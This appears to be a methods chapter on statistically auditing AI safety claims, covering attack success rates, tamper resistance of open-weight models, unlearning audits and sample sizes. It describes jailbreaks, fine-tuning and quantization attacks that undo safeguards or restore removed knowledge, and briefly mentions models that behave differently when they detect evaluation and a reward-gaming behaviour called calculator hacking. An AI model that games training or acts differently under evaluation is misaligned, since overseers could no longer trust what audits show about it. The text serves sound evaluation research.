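Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an attack success rate means little until researchers define the probability it should estimate. Their definition has three parts: the criterion for success, the distribution of harmful goals, and the conditions, such as the attacker's knowledge and resources. They also separate the criterion from the judge, the person or program that applies it. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers sent unchanged harmful requests several times each. The apparent success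 rate was 100 percent when the judge checked only for refusal phrases and 50 percent when a language model graded the answers. An informal manual review put it at 42 percent.

A rate claim should also fix the number of attempts and the sampling settings. Suppose models A and B both give harmful answers 1 percent of the time. Model A gives them at random, whatever the prompt, while model B always gives them on one prompt in a hundred and never on the rest. An attacker who tries each prompt 100 times will get a harmful answer from model A on 63 percent of prompts, but from model B on only 1 percent. Changing the sampling settings can turn one kind of model into the other. When Chouldechova and colleagues raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's outputs are, the average success rate of single attempts stayed mostly flat except at the highest settings, but the success rates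 of individual prompts changed a lot.

### Worst case

An average can hide a group of inputs on which the model often fails. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* defines a claim that rules out such groups. Let $\mu(G)$ be the share of inputs that fall in a group $G$. The claim is that for every group with $\mu(G)\ge\gamma$,

$$\Pr[\text{failure}\mid X\in G]\;\le\; q .$$

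One large enough group with a failure rate above $q$ makes the claim false. An auditor who searches through many groups will find some that look bad by chance, so the test has to allow for the search.

If γ is 1, the only group is the whole set of inputs, and the claim is an ordinary rate claim. A smaller γ makes the claim stricter, because a model with an overall failure rate of 1 percent could still fail 20 percent of the time in a group that makes up 5 percent of inputs. One of the paper's experiments used a language-model pipeline that extracted patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. Its output matched human annotations 88 percent of the time overall, but the rate in individual categories ranged from 58 to 100 percent. Although the overall rate was above the paper's 83 percent threshold, in an example run the test rejected the claim that every group with at least 5 percent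 of the cases reached that threshold.

This is a worst case over groups of inputs, so it may not cover a determined attacker. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. If only one user in a million would type a given jailbreak, it belongs to no group that the claim covers, and it could work every time. A developer who wants the claim to cover attackers has to define the inputs as prompts that attackers would send.

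### Cost

When attackers have the weights, a developer can seldom claim that an attack is impossible, but may claim that it is expensive. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, measure the expense as a hitting time. An attack $a$ starts from the released weights and fine-tunes them on a target dataset, giving weights $\theta_t$ after $t$ updates. The loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$ measures how badly the model does the forbidden task. The hitting time is the first update at which the expected loss falls to a threshold $c$:

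$$\tau(a)=\min\{t:\ \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)]\le c\}.$$

The claim is that $\tau(a)>B$ for every attack $a$ in a stated family, where $B$ is the budget. To reject it, the auditor needs only one attack from the family that reaches the threshold within the budget. Since the definition uses the expected loss over the attack's randomness, the auditor should repeat the attack with several random seeds rather than rely on one lucky run.

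Rosati and colleagues call a proven lower bound on the hitting time a certificate if it is calculated from a property of the released model. An attack-relative certificate holds for one attack, with a fixed optimizer, learning rate and set of trainable weights, so it gives no protection from someone who changes the learning rate. A robust certificate holds for every attack in a larger family.

The family of attacks also has to cover what attackers do before training. They can rescale some weights so that the model's outputs stay the same but fine-tuning works faster. Rosati and colleagues count only the training updates that follow, and point out that a compute budget would have to include the preparation. A developer may also want to count an attack as successful only if the model stays useful for other tasks.

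Published claims of this form are hard to compare because studies use different attacks, threat models and measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) responds to this problem with a toolkit that runs nine attacks on 21 open-weight models. Casper and colleagues report that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone the best fine-tuning and unlearning methods within dozens of steps. But a count of steps is ambiguous, because one step may process four examples or four thousand.

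### One sentence in four forms

With invented numbers, "hazardous biology knowledge has been removed" could become any of these claims:

- Indistinguishability: no test can separate the released model from one trained by the same recipe without 40,000 listed virology papers, beyond the limits set by ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001.
- Rate: if someone asks the model random questions from a stated bank of hazardous biology questions, once each and at default settings, experts will judge at most 1 percent of the answers correct and usable.
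- Worst case: the same limit of 1 percent holds in every group that makes up at least 5 percent of the question bank.
- Cost: none of nine listed fine-tuning attacks can bring the share of correct and usable answers up to 50 percent within 1,000 updates.

Three imaginary models show how far these claims can come apart.

| Model | Indistinguishability | Rate | Worst case | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
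| Trained without the papers, but on textbooks that cover much of the same material | True | False | False | False |
| Trained on everything, then taught to refuse questions about biology | False | True | True | False |
| Edited thoroughly, except for one topic | False | True | False | True |

The model trained on textbooks satisfies the indistinguishability claim exactly, but it answers 10 percent of the questions and learns to answer the rest in 200 updates. Rosati and colleagues prove that a model that never had the information can still learn it quickly, using an example that takes a single update. The model that refuses gives no usable answers until someone fine-tunes the refusals away. The edited model still answers 15 percent of the questions on the topic that its developer missed, but that topic makes up 5 percent of the question bank, so its overall rate is only 0.75 percent.

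The worst-case claim implies the rate claim here, because the whole question bank is one of the groups it covers. None of the other claims implies another. A developer who wants to make all of these claims has to support each one separately.

### What each form keeps of differential privacy

Four features make differential privacy convenient to audit. Its definition covers every possible test, and its guarantee holds whatever someone later does with the output (post-processing). The datasets to compare are explicit, and an auditor can plant canaries in them. Safety claims have some of these features.

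| Feature | Indistinguishability | Rate | Worst case | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers every test | Yes | No, one criterion and one prompt distribution | Every large enough group, but one criterion | Every attack in the stated family |
| Survives post-processing | Yes | No | No | Only for changes that the family includes |
| Explicit datasets to compare | Yes, if the developer can list the forget set | No | No | No |
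| Auditor can plant canaries | With access to training | Not needed | Not needed | No direct equivalent |

Post-processing includes fine-tuning. If an attacker does the same thing to an unlearned model and to a reference model, the results still satisfy the original inequality. For any attack and any budget,

$$\Pr[\text{success on unlearned model}]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\text{success on reference model}]+\delta .$$

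With ε = 0.5, an attack that succeeds on 10 percent of reference models can succeed on at most about 16.5 percent of unlearned ones. Certified unlearning therefore limits how easily an attacker can restore the data's influence, but only relative to the reference model. If the reference model is easy to retrain, the unlearned one may be too.

A low rate of harmful output can rise after a much smaller change, such as quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes quantization as one of the easiest attacks on unlearning, because it can bring back supposedly forgotten information without special prompts or further training. The effect depends on the unlearning method. The paper's own method kept memorization low after 4-bit quantization, and *KUDA* (2026) reports similar resistance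 on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Both results are empirical, so an auditor has to test each version of the model that people will use.

A differential privacy guarantee applies to two datasets that differ by one record. Certified unlearning must hold for every forget set, however large. Sarmasarkar and colleagues compare this requirement to group privacy. Under pure differential privacy, a guarantee of ε for one record weakens to $k$ε for a group of $k$ records. A standard privacy audit tests only the single-record guarantee and gives loose results for unlearning, so they had to derive new bounds. When the target of unlearning is a capability, such as knowledge of biology, there may be no forget set, because nobody can list every text that taught it to the model.

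In a privacy audit, choosing at random which canaries to include in the training data makes the confidence limits valid. For rate and worst-case claims, auditors can get the same benefit by drawing prompts at random, which needs no access to training. Cost claims are harder because an auditor can't draw a random sample from all the attacks someone might invent. Running one attack with different random seeds shows only how much that attack varies between runs.

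### Falsification and certification

An auditor can test any of these claims in two ways. In falsification, the null hypothesis is that the claim is true, and rejecting it refutes the claim. In certification, the null hypothesis is that the claim is false, and rejecting it establishes the claim at the chosen confidence level.

Suppose a developer claims a harmful output rate of at most 1 percent and the auditor grades 300 responses. If the true rate were exactly 1 percent, seven or more harmful responses would occur about 3 percent of the time, so finding that many refutes the claim with 95 percent confidence. To certify the claim, the auditor must find no harmful responses, which would happen 4.9 percent of the time if the true rate were 1 percent. If the auditor finds one to six, the audit neither refutes nor establishes the claim.

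Falsification puts the burden of proof on the auditor, and a small audit favours the developer. Certification puts the burden on the developer. Twenty responses are too few to certify a harmful-response rate of 1 percent, because a model with that rate would give only harmless responses 82 percent of the time. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They ask for 95 percent power at the smallest effect that would matter for safety. When a study finds no significant difference, they ask for an equivalence test before any claim of safety.

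An equivalence test is a form of certification for comparisons. The tester declares a margin $m$ in advance, and the null hypothesis is that two models differ by at least $m$. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), separately rejects a difference of $m$ or more in each direction. If a developer claims only that a model is no more dangerous than a reference model, one of the two tests is enough.

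Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculates how many questions such a comparison needs. When both models answer the same questions, the number depends on $p_d$, the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. For a test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power,

$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,p_d}{m^2},$$

assuming that the true difference is zero. Any real difference raises the number, and halving the margin quadruples it. In one of Singh's comparisons, two compressed versions of a model differed by only 0.58 percentage points on 1,000 mathematics questions, but they disagreed on 17.7 percent of the questions. Certifying that they were within 2 points of each other would have taken 2,730 questions. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, and none had declared a margin.

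Equivalence tests are rare in research on unlearning. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) uses one with a margin of 5 percentage points, and notes that papers in the field usually call results "similar" by inspection. The tests are easy to misread. In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), none of the comparisons between original and unlearned models on retained text passed an equivalence test, and the paper concludes that equivalence is "rejected". But a failed equivalence test means only that the data did not establish equivalence. One pair of scores, 1.0 and 0.979, differed by much less than the margin of 0.1, but the samples were too small and variable to show equivalence.

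### What testing can certify

Some claims cannot be certified by any number of trials. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a certificate as a rule for when to stop testing and assert a claim, with at most a probability α of asserting it when it is false. The number of trials needed depends on $D^*$, the average information each trial gives for distinguishing the actual system from the most similar system that violates the claim. A certificate that is sure to eventually assert a true claim needs at least $\ln(1/\alpha)/D^*$ trials on average.

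Suppose the claimed failure rate is 1 percent and the model never fails. Then $D^*$ is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, and the formula gives 298 trials at α = 0.05. Simple counting gives almost the same number, 299 harmless responses in a row. If the model fails 0.5 percent of the time, the claim is still true, but certifying it takes at least 1,900 trials on average.

If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials is enough. He and colleagues give an example of two networks with different internal structures but identical outputs, which no experiment on outputs can tell apart. Similarly, an auditor who sees only a model's responses can't certify that its weights no longer contain some knowledge, because the responses would be identical if the weights still contained it but it never appeared in the outputs.

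Worst-case and cost claims are also hard to test because they cover groups and attacks the auditor never tried. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* proves that passing an audit certifies the worst-case claim in the long run if the auditor's search would eventually find a failing group whenever one exists. A robust certificate for a cost claim over an open-ended family of attacks needs a mathematical argument about attacks nobody has run.

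Testing cannot fully certify differential privacy either. Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, prove that verifying a privacy guarantee takes at least as many samples as breaking the privacy of an algorithm that clearly violates the guarantee, so only weak guarantees are easy to verify. With no information about the algorithm, no finite number of queries can verify a guarantee with δ = 0, because the violation may involve an output too rare to appear. *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (2022) extends this result to procedures meant only to disprove such a guarantee. An audit can still refute particular false claims, but it cannot be guaranteed to catch all of them.

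Developers who offer differential privacy rely on proofs for this reason, but a proof covers only the algorithm and conditions that it assumes. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that anyone who combines a proof with an audit explain how the proof's assumptions relate to the deployed system. Most proofs of certified unlearning assume a convex loss, according to Sarmasarkar and colleagues, but the loss of a neural network is not convex.

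Certification protects against small samples but not against a weak adversary. If an auditor asks 299 plainly worded questions and gets no harmful answers, the result certifies a low rate of harmful answers only for plainly worded questions.

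## Choosing the adversary and its controls

An auditor specifies an adversary by its access to the model, its knowledge and its budget. These choices determine whether a successful attack refutes the developer's claim and how much a failed attack supports that claim.

### Levels of access

The table orders adversaries by access, from the least to the most.

| Access | What the adversary can do | Kinds of attack |
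|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send prompts and read the answers | Rephrasing, role play, repeated sampling |
| Output probabilities | See the probability the model assigns to each possible next word | Ranking candidate answers, membership inference |
| Activations | Read or change the model's internal state while it runs | Probing for hidden knowledge, steering |
| Weights | Change the model permanently | Fine-tuning, pruning, merging with another model |
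| Training procedure | Plant data or observe the training run | Canaries, altered gradients |

Anyone who has the weights can also do everything in the first three rows. Access to the training procedure is mostly useful to auditors, but some attackers have partial access. In federated learning, for example, participants train a model together and can see its updates.

In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) measured how much access matters in a privacy audit. They trained models on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a guaranteed ε of 2, and attacked them with increasingly powerful adversaries. The weakest saw only the model's predictions, while the strongest could insert gradients of its choice and see every intermediate model. With full access, the lower bound on ε matched the guarantee of 2, but under realistic restrictions it was much lower. Seeing every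 intermediate model was hardly better than seeing only the final one.

### The claim's threat model

A threat model defines which attackers a claim covers by specifying what they can see and do, what they know, and what resources they have. An attack can refute a claim only if it stays within that claim's threat model. Suppose a developer claims that users of its online service cannot get hazardous instructions from a model. An auditor who gets them by fine-tuning the weights has not refuted this claim, because users of the service cannot fine-tune the weights. The auditor has shown what could happen if someone stole the weights, which may be just as important but concerns a different claim.

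Results at one level of access can still be evidence about another. If an adversary can get the instructions with queries alone, a claim that people with the weights can't get them is also false, since they can send the same queries. An adversary's failure with the weights supports the claim that people who can only send queries can't get the instructions, as long as the auditor also tried query attacks.

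Where the threat model leaves room for choice, there are good reasons to prefer a strong adversary. Attacks improve, and a developer cannot update weights that people have already downloaded. Some earlier privacy guarantees also underestimated attackers. Nasr and colleagues describe privacy definitions that depended on the particular dataset and still allowed attacks revealing sensitive information. Differential privacy avoids this problem by covering attackers more powerful than any likely to exist.

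But a strong adversary may need unrealistic conditions. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) describes a trade-off between the power of an audit and how well its results apply to practical uses. Auditors sometimes get high bounds by training on artificial datasets, which Annamalai and colleagues point out can ruin the model's usefulness. The result is still valid for a guarantee that covers all datasets, but it is weak evidence about the model that the developer plans to release. A weaker adversary gives a better estimate of the present risk, so an auditor who can run both audits should report both results.

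Privacy auditors can sometimes tell when their adversary is strong enough. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) explains that the analysis is tight if the lower bound from an attack equals the upper bound from the proof, in which case no better attack could raise the lower bound. Claims about capabilities and refusals rarely come with a proven upper bound, so auditors need another way to tell whether a failed attack was strong enough.

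Using several kinds of attack makes an audit more informative. Casper and colleagues report that safeguards which resist one kind of tampering can fail against another, and that results depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate and the fine-tuning data. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that defences built to resist fine-tuning failed against attacks that involve no training and need less compute. Toolkits such as TamperBench make it easier to run a varied set of attacks, though every attack in the set may still be weak.

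### Discrimination

An attack's success rates against models that violate the claim, $q_1$, and against models that satisfy it, $q_0$, correspond to the true and false positive rates of a privacy audit. Kaur measures the evidence from a failed attack in bits:

$$\kappa=\left|\log_2\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right| .$$

Each bit halves the odds that the model violates the claim, and bits from independent attacks add. A successful attack gives $\log_2(q_1/q_0)$ bits of evidence that the model violates the claim.

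| $q_1$ | $q_0$ | Bits from a failure | Bits from a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.15 | 6.64 |

In the first three rows, the attack succeeds against 90 percent of the models that violate the claim, but the evidence from one failed attack falls from 3.17 bits to zero as $q_0$ rises. At $q_0 = 0.85$, five failed attacks together provide 2.92 bits, less than one failure of the attack in the first row. Measuring the success rate only on models that violate the claim would not reveal this difference.

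The attack in the last row rarely works. A failure barely changes the odds of a violation, but a single success multiplies them by 100. An auditor can therefore use an attack with a low success rate to refute a claim, as long as it almost never succeeds against acceptable models. Certifying a claim requires an attack that usually succeeds against unacceptable ones.

An attack that discriminates better between unsafe and acceptable models also needs fewer attempts. Kaur compares the attack in the first row with a fixed set of prompts, each of which elicits harm once in 1,000 attempts from an unsafe model and once in 2,000 from an acceptable one. One failure of the first-row attack is as much evidence that a model is acceptable as about 4,400 harmless responses to the fixed prompts.

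To add up the bits, the auditor must count independent attacks correctly. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the previous answers, has run one attack, and $q_1$ is the probability that the whole attack succeeds. A second attack must start again with a different expert, or a different random seed if it is automated, and carry nothing over from the first. In Kaur's view, counting each prompt as a separate attack is the most likely way to misuse the formula in the evaluator's favour.

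### An attack that works on everything

*Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of an attack with a high success rate and no discrimination. Language models convert each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers. A soft token is a list that the attacker chooses freely, so it need not correspond to any word. The attacker adds a few soft tokens to a question and adjusts them until the model produces a particular text. This requires having the model's weights and already knowing the text. Researchers had previously used such attacks to extract information from unlearned models, and took their success as evidence that the unlearning was inadequate.

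Chen and colleagues tested this reasoning on TOFU's invented authors, using two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on the authors and applied seven unlearning methods. They counted how many soft tokens it took to make each version produce the reference answers. If unlearning worked, the unlearned models should have required more soft tokens than the trained models. They also attacked the original models, which had not been trained on the authors.

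| Version | Llama 2, average soft tokens | Llama 3, average soft tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the authors | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on the authors | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained, then unlearned by one of seven methods | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

The soft-token attack extracted the answers about as easily from the original models, which had never learned them, as from the trained and unlearned models. The attack therefore cannot show that the seven unlearning methods failed. An auditor who compared only the last two rows would miss this and conclude that all seven had. The methods may still have failed, and Chen and colleagues note that simple rephrasing defeats most of them.

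No difference between any two versions was statistically significant, but that alone does not show that the versions were equally easy to attack. The lowest p-value was 0.509, for a difference of 0.45 tokens, which implies only about 50 observations per version. A test of that size would miss a true difference of one token about 70 percent of the time.

In a more convincing second experiment, Chen and colleagues used the attack to make models produce strings of random characters, which almost certainly do not appear in any training data. One soft token was enough for 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. Each soft token in these models consists of 4,096 numbers, or over 65,000 bits at 16 bits per number, while a random string of 150 characters takes fewer than 1,000 bits to specify. The attacker can therefore put the whole text into the input, and the model only has to decode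 it.

They also looked for a trace of the training data in the soft tokens by training a classifier to tell soft tokens optimized for the original models from those optimized for the trained ones. The classifier could separate its own training examples, but its results for the unlearned models were inconclusive.

A much weaker attack was more informative. Chen and colleagues also examined a published model that was supposed to have forgotten the Harry Potter books. When they rephrased the questions by hand in a chat format, the model produced all the supposedly forgotten information. A rephrased question does not contain the answer, so the information is much more likely to have come from the model.

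The first version of the paper called soft-token attacks an inadequate tool for auditing unlearning. In the published version, Chen and colleagues say that the attacks "can be" inadequate, that they can elicit any information "in a strong auditor setting", and that auditors must use them carefully. The narrower conclusion fits the evidence better, because the experiments do not rule out that an adversary with a smaller budget, or one that does not know the answer in advance, could tell the models apart.

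### Reference models and positive controls

The reference models in the TOFU experiment were the original models, which had never been trained on the data. The researchers attacked them in the same way. A reference model gives an estimate of $q_0$, and a positive control gives an estimate of $q_1$. An auditor needs both estimates to interpret the result for the model under test, as these invented success rates show.

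| Reference model | Model under test | Positive control | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 90% | Supports the claim |
| 5% | 70% | 90% | Counts against the claim |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | The attack works on everything |
| 2% | 2% | 2% | The attack is too weak |

An auditor who had no reference model could mistake the third row for a violation. The fourth row would look like good evidence for the claim if the audit had no positive control.

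The right reference model depends on the claim. If the developer claims that a model has forgotten certain data, the reference is a model trained only on the retain set. If the claim is that a capability is gone, the reference is a model that never acquired it, such as one trained on filtered data. Auditors can also use this reference to compare the speed of relearning. If the claim is only that a model is no more dangerous than those already available, the references are the models people can download. In each case the reference should match the model under test in size and general ability. An attack might fail on a much weaker reference because that model answers all difficult questions badly, which would make the model under test look worse than it should.

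A good positive control for unlearning is a model that is known to have the knowledge and has been trained to hide it, like the models that Proud and Fram trained to refuse geography questions. The model before unlearning is a worse control because it answers the forbidden questions when asked. Nearly any attack will succeed against it, so success is little evidence that the attack can recover knowledge that a model has but does not show.

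Kaur considers $q_0$ harder to estimate than $q_1$, because the auditor needs a model known to be acceptable. If no such model exists, the auditor can use an upper bound for $q_0$, which gives a lower bound on the evidence from a failed attack. The estimate of $q_1$ can also be wrong. If the model under test behaves differently when it detects an evaluation but the positive control does not, the attack will seem more discriminating than it is.

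### Choosing the attack's settings

Most attacks have settings, such as the wording of a prompt template or the learning rate for fine-tuning. Auditors usually try many combinations and report the best, which biases the result upwards. Suppose an auditor tries 40 settings on the same 100 prompts, and each setting has a true success rate of 5 percent. If their errors are independent, the best setting will by chance succeed on about 10 prompts on average, and the auditor will report 10 percent, twice the true rate.

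This bias can also lead an auditor to reject a true claim. Suppose the developer claims that no setting succeeds on more than 5 percent of prompts. If the claim were true, a single setting chosen in advance would reach 10 or more successes only 2.8 percent of the time, so the auditor could reject the claim with 95 percent confidence. With 40 settings, the probability that at least one reaches 10 successes is 68 percent.

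The remedy is to choose the setting on one set of prompts and measure its success rate on another. The lucky setting's success rate will then fall back to about 5 percent, and the probability of a false rejection will return to 2.8 percent. An auditor with too few prompts to divide can instead correct for the search by allowing each of the 40 settings one fortieth of the 5 percent error rate. This raises the number of successes needed from 10 to 14, which makes real violations harder to detect. The auditor should also run a separate search for the reference model and for the positive control, with the same number of settings, because an attack tuned only on the model under test would have an unfair advantage there.

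Attackers can also try every setting on every prompt and keep whatever works, which can succeed far more often than using one setting throughout. For one defence and one set of harmful prompts, Kuo and colleagues found that an attack with a randomly chosen setting succeeded 4 percent of the time, while an attack with a setting chosen on separate validation prompts succeeded 58 percent of the time. At least one of the 96 settings worked on 73 percent of prompts. For a model whose weights are public, the 73 percent figure may well be the relevant one, because an attacker can try all 96 settings.

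Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make mistakes. If a judge wrongly counts 1 percent of harmless responses as harmful, and its errors are independent, then 96 attempts will produce at least one false success on 62 percent of prompts. The auditor should therefore allow 96 attempts on the reference model as well, and have people check the responses the judge counted as successes.

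### A developer as the adversary

The best-resourced adversary is often the developer. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning infrastructure, the ability to collect specialized data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could do a great deal of further training but not build a comparable model from scratch.

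OpenAI used its own training methods on a nearly final version of the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 120 billion parameters. It first trained the model to refuse almost no unsafe prompts, without reducing its general ability. It then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and in cybersecurity, with access to a terminal.

The cybersecurity test used separate sets of challenges for training, selection and measurement. OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles whose solution is a hidden string. It used a second set to decide when to stop training and a third, of professional difficulty, for the final measurement. It also blocked websites that contained solutions.

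OpenAI compared the results with those of its closed model o3, which it had already judged below the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to classify dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals. It also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models that it did not fine-tune: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

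The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and scored lower on the others. On a set of outside tests, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, fine-tuning improved scores slightly at most, within the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not significantly advance the frontier.

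OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open-weight models, which makes this comparison hard to interpret. OpenAI acknowledges that the comparison underestimates what those models could do at worst. The omission strengthens OpenAI's conclusion where another model already matched the fine-tuned gpt-oss. But where gpt-oss scored higher, the difference could come from the model or from the extra training.

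Some of the cybersecurity tests could not show whether gpt-oss was more or less dangerous than o3, because every model scored zero in five simulated networks unless it received hints. The zeros are still evidence that the models lacked important skills, since OpenAI expected a human professional to solve all five.

The adversary may also have been weaker than its budget suggests. OpenAI notes that it used small training sets and simple tools, and did no further pretraining to restore the hazardous material it had filtered out. It also estimated that the success rate on professional challenges could reach 75 percent, but only with 367 attempts at each. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but doing so unnoticed on a live system would be harder.

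METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. One was to check the results on the protocol test, where an earlier version had overestimated performance. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR's nondisclosure agreement required it to get OpenAI's approval for its report. The threat model excluded better-resourced groups, such as a biology company that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights.

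OpenAI itself points out a further weakness of comparison with existing models. A series of releases could each add a little to what is already available and together bring open-weight models to a dangerous level. A fixed threshold would prevent this. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not publish them or share them with METR, so outsiders cannot tell how close the fine-tuned model came to the "High" level.

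## Sample size, power and stopping rules

An audit with a good adversary is still weak if it has too few independent trials or if the auditor decides when to stop by looking at the results.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose an auditor draws prompts at random, the model answers each one once, and none of the answers is harmful. If the true rate of harmful answers were $p$, then $n$ independent trials would all be clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The auditor can rule out any rate for which this probability is 5 percent or less. For a rate of 1 percent,

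$$0.99^n\le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298.1 .$$

With 299 clean trials, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the number of trials needed is about $3/p$. A bound of 0.1 percent takes 2,995 clean trials, and a bound of 0.01 percent takes 29,956. The same arithmetic limits the ε that a privacy audit can report.

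Many acceptable models would fail this test. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent completes 299 trials without a failure only 22 percent of the time. The auditor can instead plan a larger test that allows a few failures. At most one failure in 473 trials, or two in 628, also bounds the rate below 1 percent. The model with a 0.5 percent failure rate would pass the 628-trial test 39 percent of the time.

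The auditor has to choose one of these tests before starting. If the auditor plans 299 trials but extends the test to 473 after seeing one failure, a model with a failure rate of exactly 1 percent has a 7.6 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent. If the auditor would also extend to 628 after a second failure, the chance is 9.3 percent.

Even a harmful-answer rate of 0.1 percent would produce about a thousand harmful answers in a million requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a deployed model often receives orders of magnitude more queries than its evaluators tried. The paper develops a continuous measure of each query's risk, which is informative even when the answer is harmless.

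Developers with many users can run much larger tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. They stated in advance that they could detect new kinds of misbehaviour occurring in about 0.003 percent of conversations, assuming their automated audit would catch every kind that appeared at least ten times.

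Williams and colleagues predicted that one behaviour, a way of gaming the training process that they call calculator hacking, would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but they later observed a rate of 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real service, which a larger sample would not have fixed.

### Detecting a difference between two models

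Developers often claim that a new model is safer than the old one. Testing this takes far more prompts than bounding one model's rate, because chance affects both counts. If the models have harmful-answer rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and answer separate sets of prompts, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

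prompts per model. To detect a fall from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, this comes to about 3,679 prompts per model, twelve times as many as the zero-failure bound. With the 95 percent power that Vaccaro and colleagues ask for, it rises to about 6,440.

Testing both models on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. In the best case, the safer model fails only on prompts where the other model also fails, and about 1,240 prompts are enough. If the two models' failures are unrelated, using the same prompts doesn't reduce the number needed.

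Kaur, of APIsec's research laboratory, calculated the power of eight evaluation suites to detect this halving, and none reached 80 percent. The table shows four of the suites. The simulated figures are Kaur's, and the others come from solving the formula above for power.

| Suite | Prompts | Power, simulated | Power, from the formula | Upper limit on the rate after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
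| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 15.9% | 1.19% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 20.5% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 23.9% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench, Chinese subset | 2,100 | 59.3% | 59.2% | 0.14% |

The two calculations agree closely. A benchmark the size of AdvBench can therefore show that one model's rate is below 1 percent, but it would miss a halving of that rate about three times out of four. Common harms are easier to compare, since detecting a fall from 8 to 4 percent takes about 430 prompts per model, and four of the eight suites have enough power for that.

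These figures depend only on the number of prompts and assumed rates of harm, so they cannot be used to rank the suites by quality. XSTest mainly tests whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions.

### Prompts that resemble one another

All these formulas assume independent trials. But benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures this dependence. It is 1 if prompts from the same template always have the same outcome, and 0 if they are no more alike than prompts from different templates. With $m$ prompts per template, $n$ prompts give about as much information as

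$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Even a weak correlation matters. With 25 prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, a benchmark of 1,000 prompts is worth about 294.

Real correlations can be much stronger. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The average correlation within a rule was 0.9, so more than 5,000 questions gave as much information as about 130 independent ones.

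The correlation also depends on what the auditor estimates. In an experiment in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows were worth 217 independent observations for estimating the median and 621 for the 95th percentile. An auditor who wants the rate of harmful answers should therefore calculate ρ from the harmful and harmless outcomes, not from an average harmfulness score.

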